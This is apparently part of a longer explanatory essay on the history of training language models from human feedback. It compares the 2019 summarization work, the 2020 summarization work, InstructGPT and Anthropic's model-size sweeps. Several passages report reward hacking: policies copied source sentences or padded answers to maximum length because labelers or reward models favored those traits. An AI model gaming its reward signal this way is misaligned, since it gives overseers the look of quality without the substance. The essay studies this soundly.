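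Others had trained text generators on human judgments before Ziegler and colleagues, who cite Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) on translation and Jaques and colleagues (2019) on conversation. Böhm and colleagues (2019) fitted a reward function to human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred summaries from a policy trained on that reward function to summaries from one trained on ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap with a human-written summary. These projects used smaller networks, so human judgments can help somewhat without a large language model. Training on ROUGE can make summaries worse, though, so the ROUGE-trained policy was a weak baseline.

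### The 2019 model could learn a style

In the style experiments, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters continued short excerpts from books. Labelers saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive one. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 of these choices to fine-tune the model for each task. Labelers then preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

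In one published example, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The untuned model continued with neutral dialogue, while in all three random samples from the model trained on human choices, the officer smiles. This isn't difficult to learn, but labelers preferred that model 77% of the time over one trained to score well on an automatic classifier of product reviews.

The reward model, PPO and the KL penalty worked together on the 2019 model, so RLHF does not always require a more capable model. Any explanation of the disappointing results has to include what was different about summarization.

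### How the summarizers came to copy

The summarization experiments used Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Both come with human-written reference summaries. Reddit users often add a short version of their own post, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and the news sites print a few highlights with each article. Ziegler and colleagues trained their main summarizers on 60,000 labeler choices per dataset, without using the reference summaries.

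Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the untuned model's 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 91% of the time on news articles. They also preferred them to the reference summaries, 96% and 84% of the time.

After training on human feedback, the 2019 summarization model mostly copied from the source text, reusing whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. It did choose which sentences to copy. It started 28% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi". This selectivity may owe little to the training, since the untuned model also skipped greetings. Always copying the first three sentences worked slightly better, winning 55% of comparisons with the trained model on Reddit and 60% on news.

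The labelers' instructions help explain the copying. Labelers had to reject summaries containing information that wasn't in the text, but they had no instructions about copying. The untuned model was accurate when it copied and usually got facts wrong when it used its own words, so labelers who chose accurate summaries mostly chose copied ones. As a result, PPO made copying more common.

That doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to the reference summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the work, says that labelers wanted to work fast and could do so by choosing summaries that copied. The policy correctly learned this preference for copying. More labels of the same kind might not have helped. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000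 choices beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, although differences between training runs could account for some of that.

The team's data collection made the problem hard to see. Labelers judged new outputs while the policy was still training, typically returning answers within about 30 minutes. Scale AI, which managed the labelers, checked their work by mixing in test questions on which trusted labelers had agreed. These questions used outputs from the untuned model, which at first looked the same as the policy's outputs but no longer did once the policy had started to copy. The test questions then measured how well people judged a kind of text that the policy no longer produced. Even when Scale caught a careless labeler, that person's answers might already have gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered a fall in quality only after a training run had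 ended, and concluded that data quality was the limiting factor.

The researchers collected data live, during training, to keep the reward model reliable as the policy moved away from its starting point. Labelers preferred summarizers trained this way to ones trained on 60,000 choices collected in advance, 64% of the time on Reddit and 65% on news. The researchers needed fresh outputs, but not every half hour, so they planned to collect the next data in large batches and check each batch before using it.

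The labelers may also have been partly right to prefer copied sentences in news summaries. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that their carefully trained labelers rated an article's first three sentences above the reference summary, at 6.23 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The copied sentences' greater length explained most of this gap, but not all. The researchers reviewed 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which the labeler strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. The references were the articles' highlights, which often assume that the reader has seen the headline.

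The evidence that the 2019 labelers judged summaries poorly is stronger for Reddit posts. They preferred a post's first three sentences to its reference summary 97% of the time, while the 2020 labelers gave simple copying low ratings. But the 2020 team had removed many bad reference summaries, so the two groups were not judging quite the same material.

### Would a penalty on copying have been enough?

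An obvious remedy, telling labelers to mark down copied summaries, would have forced the model to paraphrase, which the 2019 model did badly. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a supervised model to imitate the reference summaries, then trained a version of it on human feedback. They checked the accuracy of 30 summaries per dataset from each model. The shares of copied sentences below are derived from figures OpenAI published.

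| 2019 model | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Only the model that copied most of its sentences was reliable. The paraphrasing models often swapped people's names or joined parts of several sentences into a false statement. These errors look like failures to understand the text, as one would expect from a weak base model. Human feedback raised the supervised model's score by three summaries out of 30 on Reddit and one out of 30 on news, and chance could easily produce either gain.

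A weak paraphraser also makes a careful labeler's job harder. Suppose each of the four summaries in a set independently has a 20% chance of being accurate, which was the untuned model's overall rate. Then 41% of the sets contain no accurate summary, and the labeler has to pick the least misleading one. The other 59% contain at least one, so careful labels would still have given the policy something to learn from. But the reward model would have had to detect what made those summaries accurate, and in 2019 it was no more capable than the policy.

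However, the evidence that the models lacked ability is incomplete. The model that paraphrased after human feedback learned from the same kind of hasty labels as the one that copied, and those labels did little to teach its reward model to distinguish accurate paraphrases from inaccurate ones. The supervised model learned from reference summaries, some of which contained facts missing from the source, and this may have taught it to invent facts. No one trained a paraphrasing model of this size on careful labels. The labeling is enough to explain why the model copied. Limited ability probably also made any summaries it wrote in its own words worse, but the 2019 results can't separate that effect from the effect of bad labels.

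### The second attempt at summarization

Stiennon and colleagues addressed the labeling problem. They collected comparisons in large batches and retrained their models between batches. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of the project, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves so they could explain what they wanted. They then trained the labelers on shared examples, answered questions in a chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls and dismissed the weakest performers.

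Labelers also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss, and it kept labelers from using the old shortcut of judging a summary just by checking whether its sentences appeared in the post.

The models changed at the same time. The new policies had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The smaller was only 1.7 times the size of the 2019 model, but it was trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens from books, Wikipedia and a wide crawl of the web, as well as the web pages used for GPT-2. The difference in ability may therefore have been larger than the difference in size.

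Both the policy and the reward model now started from a supervised summarizer instead of the base model. The team trained it on Reddit data after removing nearly 20,000 duplicate posts and keeping only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They trained several copies of each reward model with different random seeds and kept the best. The separate value network is the only change from the 2019 method that they tested by itself. It raised reward model scores, but they didn't report whether people preferred the resulting summaries.

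The number of labels changed very little. The 2020 dataset has about 65,000 comparisons between two summaries, while the 2019 project collected 60,000 choices among four for each summarization task. Each choice among four ranks one summary above three others, so the 2019 data arguably contained more comparisons. The earlier project is therefore unlikely to have failed for lack of labels.

The smaller of the new summarizers beat the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for the far larger supervised model. This result is more credible than the 2019 copying model's 96% win rate because the new labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

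Labelers gave 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries a perfect overall score, compared with 23% of the reference summaries. The model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although all its human feedback was on summaries of Reddit posts.

The policies still exploited labelers' preferences. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI says the models converged on the maximum length allowed. This was less damaging than copying, since length accounted for only about 5 points of the win rate, partly because summaries were limited to 48 tokens.

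Some weak evidence also suggests that ability still mattered. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of each summary's pairs of neighboring words that also appeared in the post. After training on human feedback, this overlap rose from 49% to 53% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and fell from 49% to 46% for the larger one. Overlap also rose for the smaller model and fell for the larger one on news articles. A weaker model might well learn to copy more because it is more likely to make mistakes when it paraphrases. But the differences are small and come from a single policy at each size, so the pattern could be due to chance.

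Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, and the training data took thousands of hours of labelers' time, along with a good deal of the researchers'. The team couldn't afford to pay labelers to spend the same effort writing example summaries for a supervised model. Its supervised models instead imitated summaries that Reddit users had casually written of their own posts, while the RLHF models learned from trained contractors' feedback. Supervised fine-tuning on equally good data might therefore have closed some of the gap between 61% and 43%.

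OpenAI credited both engineering and scale, saying that it had invested heavily in data quality and that part of the success came from scaling up the policy and the reward model.

### From summaries to open instructions

InstructGPT applied the method to a much broader range of tasks. Only 4% of the prompts in its reward-model data were requests for a summary. Almost half were requests to generate text, such as a story or an email, and others were for ideas, answers or rewriting. Labelers could therefore no longer learn one definition of quality and apply it to every prompt.

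Ouyang and colleagues chose the labelers for InstructGPT with a screening test. Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank outputs much as the researchers did, and write good answers to delicate prompts. About 40 contractors joined the project, half as many as in 2020.

InstructGPT was trained on three sets of prompts. Supervised fine-tuning used roughly 13,000 prompts, nearly 90% of them written by labelers. The reward model learned from ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 customer prompts, with no human labels. Each ranking covered four to nine outputs, so the 33,000 rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, so they provide less information than the same number of separate comparisons.

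A better model directly improved the engineering here, because OpenAI could collect customer prompts only once it had a useful model. People seldom gave plain instructions to GPT-3, so labelers had to write the first ones. OpenAI used those to train an early InstructGPT by supervised fine-tuning and offered it to customers in early 2021. Customers then supplied realistic instructions by using it. If the base model had been too weak to attract users, the researchers would have had to rely on prompts written by labelers.

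Training InstructGPT took little computation compared with training its base model, GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measure computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, which together are less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. These figures leave out labelers' pay and earlier experiments, but Ouyang and colleagues report that even with those included, the cost was a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3.

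The training procedure changed less between 2020 and 2022 than between 2019 and 2020. InstructGPT kept the initial supervised training, the close work with labelers and the separate value network. Its main addition was to mix in some of GPT-3's original training text, which limited the loss of performance on ordinary benchmarks.

### Where failure turned into success

| | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
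|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Style; summaries of Reddit posts and news | Summaries of Reddit posts | Open instructions |
| Policy size (parameters) | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| Original training text | One collection of web pages | Wider web crawl, books, Wikipedia | Broad internet text |
| Start of reinforcement learning | Base model, for the main summarizers | Supervised summarizer | Supervised assistant |
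| Reward model | Same size as the policy | Same size as the policy | 6 billion parameters for every policy |
| Human judgments | 5,000 (style) or 60,000 (summaries) choices among four | About 65,000 comparisons of two | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
| Collection | During training, for the main summarizers | In batches | Mostly on outputs of supervised models |
| Labelers | Freelancers managed by Scale AI | About 80 contractors trained by the researchers | About 40 screened and trained contractors |
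| Value network | Shared with the policy | Separate | Separate |
| Outputs sampled in reinforcement learning | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Outcome | Style learned; summaries mostly copied | Summaries preferred to the references | Answers preferred to GPT-3's |

Summarization went from failure to success between the first two projects, while the smallest policy grew by a factor of 1.7. Models grew to 175 billion parameters later, when the task also became broader. If summarization has a capability threshold, the 1.3-billion-parameter model of 2020 was above it, with less than 1% of the parameters of the largest GPT-3. So RLHF for summarization did not require a model as big as GPT-3. Following open-ended instructions may have required a larger model than summarization did, though even the smallest InstructGPT did well.

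The comparison gives no comparable lower limit. The 2019 summarizer combined a weaker model with crude labeling, and either could have ruined it.

The engineering explanation deserves some extra weight because it was offered before the result was known. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues blamed data quality and said they would switch to collecting data in batches. The next team made that change, along with others aimed at the same problem, and the problem largely went away. But someone who had blamed the model in 2019 would also have predicted success in 2020, since the model had improved too.

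Using reinforcement learning to train one more model, the size of the 2019 one, would have come close to separating the capability and engineering explanations. Early in the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues trained a supervised summarizer with 750 million parameters, almost exactly the size of the 2019 model. Their labelers made nearly 11,000 comparisons that included its summaries. But every policy they list as trained with reinforcement learning has either 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters.

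## The same training at different model sizes

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave models of very different sizes the same human judgments and nearly the same training. These projects came closer than the summarization work to separating the effects of size and method. If human-feedback training needs a capable model, the smallest models should have gained little or nothing.

### InstructGPT at three sizes

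Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Labelers liked all three much better than plain GPT-3. They preferred even the smallest to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, including when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to write that prompt.

This comparison of a small tuned model with a large untuned one shows that the small model benefited a lot from tuning, unless labelers preferred the untuned 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 to the untuned 175-billion-parameter one, which is unlikely. Some of the benefit came from supervised fine-tuning, which all three models went through first, but reinforcement learning improved on that. Any threshold for following open instructions must therefore lie below the ability of the smallest GPT-3 used here. The comparison doesn't show whether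 small models benefit as much as large ones, because the large model in it was untuned.

However, the smallest policy, with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained with a reward model almost five times its size. Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, partly to make the policies easier to compare and partly because 175-billion-parameter reward models took a lot of compute and were unstable to train. The 2019 summarizer's reward model, by contrast, was no larger than the summarizer. InstructGPT therefore shows that a 1.3-billion-parameter policy can learn from a larger, more capable reward model, but doesn't show whether one its own size would have been enough.

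The smallest model also got the most tuning. The researchers used it to choose the batch size and the length of training, presumably because its runs took little compute. They had enough compute to try only two learning rates for the largest model. The 175-billion-parameter policy may therefore have been further from its best settings than the smallest one, which would make the advantage of size look smaller than it is.

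### The tax was largest on the largest model

OpenAI limited InstructGPT's losses on ordinary benchmarks by alternating the PPO updates with updates on GPT-3's original training text. The policy then maximized

average of R(x,y) + γ × average of log π(original text)

where R is the reward minus the KL penalty, as before, and the second term is higher when the policy still predicts ordinary text well. The researchers set γ to 27.8 for all three sizes. They used eight pieces of original text for every output the policy sampled, which doubled the training time.

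The following figures, derived from the scores Ouyang and colleagues published, show the change in points from plain GPT-3 when the prompt contains worked examples. "Mixed" means that the training included the original text.

| Test | 1.3B, RLHF alone | 1.3B, mixed | 6B, RLHF alone | 6B, mixed | 175B, RLHF alone | 175B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions on a passage) | −11 | −1 | −10 | +1 | −18 | 0 |
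| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | −4 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −7 | −2 |
| QuAC (conversation about a passage) | −4 | +3 | −1 | +1 | −9 | +2 |
| French to English | −10 | −4 | −6 | −2 | −13 | −3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 | −3 | +3 |

With RLHF alone, the largest model lost the most on all five tests. It started with the highest scores, so it had more to lose, but if the alignment tax affected only weak models, one would expect the largest model to lose the least. Mixing the original text into training removed most of the loss at every size and had little effect on labelers' preferences. A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't restore the scores, and it made the reward much worse.

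The correction worked less well when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP, the smallest mixed model still lost 3 points, the middle one 9 and the largest 12.

Mixing also had a side effect that could easily pass for a capability threshold. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite an answer based on a popular myth. These are the shares of answers that an automatic judge rated true:

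| | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| RLHF alone | 55% | 59% | 76% |
| RLHF, mixed (InstructGPT) | 30% | 48% | 71% |

RLHF alone raised the smallest model's truthfulness score by 23 points, but mixing in the original text removed the gain, so the recipe OpenAI chose for other reasons prevented the improvement, not the model's size. Comparing only the first and last rows would wrongly suggest that models need more than 1.3 billion parameters before human feedback can make them more truthful. This apparent threshold also depends on the measure. If an answer has to be informative as well as true, the smallest InstructGPT gained 9 points over GPT-3.

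### Seven sizes at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues covered a wider range, training seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose between pairs of replies. The researchers also tested the models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language.

RLHF lowered the small models' benchmark scores, a loss that Bai and colleagues call a severe tax. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF when the prompt contained no examples, and about equally well when it contained some. The researchers put the boundary at about 10 billion parameters. The same pattern appeared in models first trained on computer code. RLHF on ordinary conversation made the small ones worse at programming and the large ones slightly better, although a prompt with a few coding examples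 helped the largest one more than RLHF did.

They concluded that researchers who worked only with small models could have drawn the wrong lessons about large ones. This is the best experimental support for a threshold from either company, and it comes from a group whose founders had committed to scale before the experiment.

The crowdworkers' choices don't show the same boundary. Bai and colleagues report that models more than 50 times smaller than the largest still improved. Those models had about a billion parameters or fewer, roughly the size of the 2019 summarizer.

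The small models also improved about as much as the large ones. Bai and colleagues turned the crowdworkers' choices into Elo scores, the scale used to rank chess players, on which a given gap always corresponds to the same win rate. A gap of 150 points, for example, means that the better model wins 70% of the time. When they plotted the scores against model size, the line for the RLHF models ran roughly parallel to that of the models they had started from. If the gap is constant, people would prefer the trained model to the one it started from about as often at small sizes as at large ones.

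During much of the training, a policy's reward rose in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. When the same reward model scored every policy, small and large policies gained about the same reward for a given divergence. Bai and colleagues suggested that one could predict how good a large model would become from its starting score and a small model's training run. This prediction would fail if training helped only models above a certain size.

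### Why people and benchmarks disagreed

So the same models show a threshold at about 10 billion parameters on benchmarks but not in people's preferences. These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. A crowdworker sees two replies to a request and picks the more helpful one. The benchmarks mostly check which of several fixed answers the model gives the highest probability, in a rigid format that may look nothing like the replies it has learned to write. RLHF can make a model's replies more helpful while lowering its benchmark scores.

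Model size seems to matter mainly for how much RLHF damages a model's other skills. Bai and colleagues point to earlier findings that larger models lose less of what they know when they learn something new. A large model may be able to learn to be an assistant without losing much else, while a small one has to overwrite other skills. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models improved only when the prompt contained no examples. This suggests that RLHF taught them to recognize what kind of answer was wanted, which examples would have shown them anyway, and that it probably didn't add much knowledge.

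The boundary also looks sharper than it should because the multiple-choice tests listed the possible answers in the prompt, which helped large models and hurt small ones. Bai and colleagues say this made some results appear to improve suddenly with size, and they call that appearance "arguably misleading".

OpenAI's results are a bigger problem for the idea of a boundary at 10 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, which both companies used, RLHF alone lowered the score of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model by 4 points when the prompt contained no examples, while Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model improved. Size alone therefore can't guarantee an improvement. The companies' methods differed in several ways, since OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning on written answers and used a KL penalty 20 times as strong, and nobody has shown which difference mattered. When OpenAI mixed the original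 training text into RLHF, even its 1.3-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than plain GPT-3. Anthropic found that RLHF lowered the scores of small models, but OpenAI largely removed such losses by changing the training, so they aren't good evidence of a capability threshold.

### Help and handicaps for the small models

Anthropic's sweep varied more than the size of the policy. Some of the other differences favored the small models and some counted against them.

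The small models got their biggest advantage before RLHF, when Anthropic trained them to imitate a larger model. The lower of the two parallel lines is for models that already had this training. Anthropic gave a 52-billion-parameter model the long prompt of assistant conversations that Askell and colleagues had written, recorded its predictions on a large body of text, and trained models of every size to reproduce them, a technique called context distillation. Even the 13-million-parameter policy therefore started as an imitation of a prompted model 4,000 times its size. OpenAI had no comparable model to learn from in 2019. The gap between the parallel lines shows what RLHF added to distillation, and RLHF might add more or less to a small model trained only on ordinary text.

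The comparison data put the small models at a disadvantage because almost all of it compared outputs of 52-billion-parameter models. The reward models had learned to judge writing of that quality, so their scores were less reliable for small policies, which write differently. Bai and colleagues found it "quite interesting" that the small policies improved anyway. They also mention that this mismatch may have contributed to the small models' losses on benchmarks.

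Small policies were also harder to train. Their learning curves were less stable, so the researchers stopped some runs early. They don't claim to have found the best settings, and say they expect to do better with more experience.

One of Anthropic's experiments resembles the conditions of 2019 more closely than any other in either project. The researchers trained all seven policies twice, first against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and then each against a reward model of its own size. A separate 52-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. The small policies trained against equally small reward models eventually did poorly. The policies were the same size in both cases, so the smaller reward models must have caused the difference.

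This finding makes it plausible that the reward model caused some of what went wrong in 2019. But the evidence is weakened because the final judgments came from a reward model rather than people, and because the small reward models were trained on comparisons of the 52-billion-parameter models' outputs rather than of the text they would have to score. Ziegler and colleagues avoided that mismatch by collecting judgments of their own small policy's outputs. A small reward model trained on suitable comparisons might have done better than Anthropic's did.

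A recent experiment found a similar problem in a much more capable model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models ranging from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer length was much more stable, and the policy got its best score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests. The smallest reward model here was nine times the size of the one from 2019, so how the reward model compares with the policy it judges may matter more than whether it passes some fixed size.

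### When larger models gain less

The later sweeps don't agree on whether the benefit grows with size. Hou and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from training with a 32-billion-parameter reward model, and they saw the same decline with a 200-billion-parameter one. This weakens the explanation that the reward model was too small to judge the larger policies. They compared the policies at each size only by how many mathematics, programming and science problems the policies got right, not by how much people liked them.

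Gains in accuracy are hard to compare across models that start from different scores. Hou and colleagues found that RLHF raised a small policy's accuracy by 4.4 points and a large one's by 1.9. Suppose, for illustration, that the small policy started at 40% and the large one at 75%. RLHF would then have eliminated 7.3% of the small policy's errors and 7.6% of the large one's. By that measure the large policy would have benefited slightly more, even though its gain in points was less than half as big.

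*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports more encouraging results for large models. The researchers developed two improvements to RLHF on a smaller model: a way of selecting training prompts and an early emphasis on mathematics and code. Both also worked on a larger model, and the researchers describe the trend with size as positive. If that holds generally, better engineering remains valuable as models grow. The results provide little evidence about how capable a model must be to benefit.

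*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) found a benefit at every size it tested. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters on the human comparisons that Anthropic had released, using a version of DPO that adds noise to protect the labelers' privacy. The trained models won more than 70% of the time against models that had received only a private form of supervised fine-tuning. The Qwen2.5 models are well suited to comparing sizes because they share a similar design and similar training text. But a benefit in small recent models is little evidence about a threshold near GPT-2's ability.

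*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters to write stories, with a 4-billion-parameter judge choosing the better of two drafts. Here too, larger policies reached higher final scores when the judge had been trained to give only a verdict. When the judge had been trained to reason before its verdict, the largest policy had the highest peak, but reached it after about 130 training steps and then got worse. The two smallest were still near their best when the recorded training ended at about 460 steps. A larger policy may find and exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, although Raychev and colleagues say their data don't establish this.

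These are final scores, not gains, so they can't show that large policies benefited more. The scores also came from another language model trained on Reddit votes, which had its own weaknesses. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the policy's outputs began with the same line when its score was highest.

Still, in these experiments a larger judge nearly made up for a smaller policy. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 1,645 Elo points over its five best checkpoints. A 4-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 1,630. The smallest InstructGPT had the same kind of help from its 6-billion-parameter reward model.

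Larger models have a clearer advantage when the reward depends on getting something right. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) says that larger models gain less from traditional RLHF but more from reinforcement learning for reasoning. It notes that researchers had little success reproducing the training of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1-Zero on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, unless the models first learned from long worked examples.

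*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a similar advantage for larger models that complete tasks with software tools. A 7-billion-parameter model learned faster and more steadily than models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and it performed better by the end of training. When the only reward was for completing the task, the smallest model struggled to make any progress at first.

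Part of the explanation is probably that a weak model rarely receives an all-or-nothing reward, a problem that human comparisons largely avoid. But the 7-billion-parameter model learned fastest under all four reward schemes in the tool-use experiments, so rare rewards can't be the whole explanation. A threshold in this kind of training also wouldn't imply one in RLHF.

In the smallest models, preference training can change the probabilities a model assigns without changing much else. In *MedLLM* (2026), DPO trained a 0.1-billion-parameter medical model to favor correct answers over incorrect ones by a much wider margin, but its accuracy barely improved. The model mostly became more confident in distinctions it could already make. That is a poor result for medical questions, though it might be enough for learning a style.

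Using the same settings at every size can put small models at a disadvantage. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) tested several kinds of preference training on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. It retuned every method because the best settings for small models could be very different from the best ones at 7 billion to 8 billion parameters. After retuning, win rates were higher on the small models than on the big ones. Without it, poor results caused by the settings might have been blamed on the models.

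### The threshold that better instruction tuning removed

In instruction tuning, a related kind of training, researchers have already mistaken the limits of a recipe for the limits of small models. Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on tasks phrased as instructions. A Google team introduced a version called FLAN in 2021 in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. The team trained models on about 60 existing datasets and tested them on kinds of task that the training had left out. This early version made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at those tasks, and the team suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity.

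That explanation was reasonable, and it implied that the method didn't suit small models. A year later, *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* reported that Flan-T5 models improved at every size from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. The smallest is one hundredth the size of the 8-billion-parameter model that FLAN had made worse.

Both the training set and the base model had changed. The new training set had more than 1,800 tasks instead of about 60 datasets. Some of its prompts contained worked examples, and some of its answers included the reasoning behind them. The new base model, T5, has a separate component for reading the input, and it had originally learned to fill in missing stretches of text instead of only continuing it. If Flan-T5 were the only evidence, the new architecture could explain the entire difference in results.

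But the same project also trained an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM, which continues text as FLAN's models did, and that model improved too. The larger and more varied training set is therefore the most likely reason the threshold disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because PaLM had different original training data and the two projects used different tests.

The history of instruction tuning shows that a failure at 8 billion parameters established little about what models of that size could learn. It doesn't prove that RLHF's apparent thresholds will disappear in the same way, because instruction tuning imitates known answers and involves no human comparisons.

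A large model did not guarantee success either. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 900,000 of FLAN's examples and tested it on their customers' prompts. It did no better than plain GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and worse than the model they had fine-tuned on answers to about 13,000 prompts of their own. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time. The researchers thought this was partly because FLAN consisted largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

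## What more labels, better labelers and larger reward models each buy

The experiments across model sizes mostly kept the labels fixed. To compare the effects of labels and size, researchers need a measure that responds to both. A convenient one is the reward model's accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the output the labeler preferred. Random guessing would be right about half the time, and no reward model can be right every time because labelers disagree with one another.

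### Trading labels for parameters

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 of their comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, doubling the parameters raises accuracy about as much as tripling the comparisons. The table applies these rates to the 2019 reward model, which had 774 million parameters, and the two main ones from 2020.

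| Change in reward model | Doublings | Expected gain in accuracy | Labels needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 774 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.75 | 1.3 points | 2.3 times as many |
| 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters | 3.1 | 5.6 points | 34 times as many |

The second row favors the capability explanation. The 2019 team collected 60,000 choices for each summarization task. Multiplying that by 34 gives about 2 million, far more than any of these projects could afford. But the first row matters more for explaining why summarization began to work. The smaller summarizer of 2020 already beat the human-written references, and its reward model had only 1.3 billion parameters. The extra parameters would have added little more than a point of accuracy. The newer model's better training text may have added more, but we can't tell from these rates because all seven reward models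 belonged to the newer family.

Some of the models were also much smaller than the 2019 model, and Stiennon and colleagues describe a steady gain with size rather than a size at which learning begins.

The 34-fold figure is only a rough guide. The experiment covered three doublings of the data, and a 34-fold increase would require five more. Accuracy would probably level off before then, since the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single human judge.

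The rates may not apply to other projects either. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on their own conversations rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of both model size and the amount of data. When they trained their models on the comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, the trends followed no simple rule.

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, a survey by Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2024), concludes from the experiments of Gao and colleagues that doubling the data helps more than quadrupling the size of the reward model. In those experiments, a reward model with 680 million parameters and 16,000 comparisons did better than one with 3 billion parameters and 8,000 comparisons. At the rates Stiennon and colleagues found, the larger model should have done better, since quadrupling the model would add 3.6 points and doubling the data only 1.1.

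The two experiments differ in several ways that could account for this. Gao and colleagues spread 8,000 comparisons over many kinds of prompts, so there were few for each kind, while Stiennon and colleagues had a single task. Gao and colleagues also took their labels from another reward model, so the labels contained no random errors, which makes each additional label more informative. Finally, they measured the quality of the outputs that the reward model selected, not the reward model's accuracy. Nobody has separated these causes, so it would be unwise to say in general that either size or data matters more.

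Average accuracy also doesn't show which errors a larger reward model avoids. Stiennon and colleagues took reference summaries and reversed the roles of the people in them. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original 92.9% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter one 97.2%, so the larger model made fewer than half as many mistakes. The 2019 models often reversed roles in this way when they paraphrased. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, less than twice the size of the 2019 one, could usually detect the error, at least with the newer training text and the 2020 labels.

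### From accuracy to better outputs

A more accurate reward model is useful only if the policy trained on it writes better answers. Gao and colleagues tested this with a large reward model in place of people. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on 90,000 comparisons.

Their formula for the true reward, given earlier, was d (a − b log d), where d measures how far the policy has moved. Under reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward models grew. A small fall in b makes a large difference, because the highest true reward the policy can reach is

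b × e^(a/b − 1)

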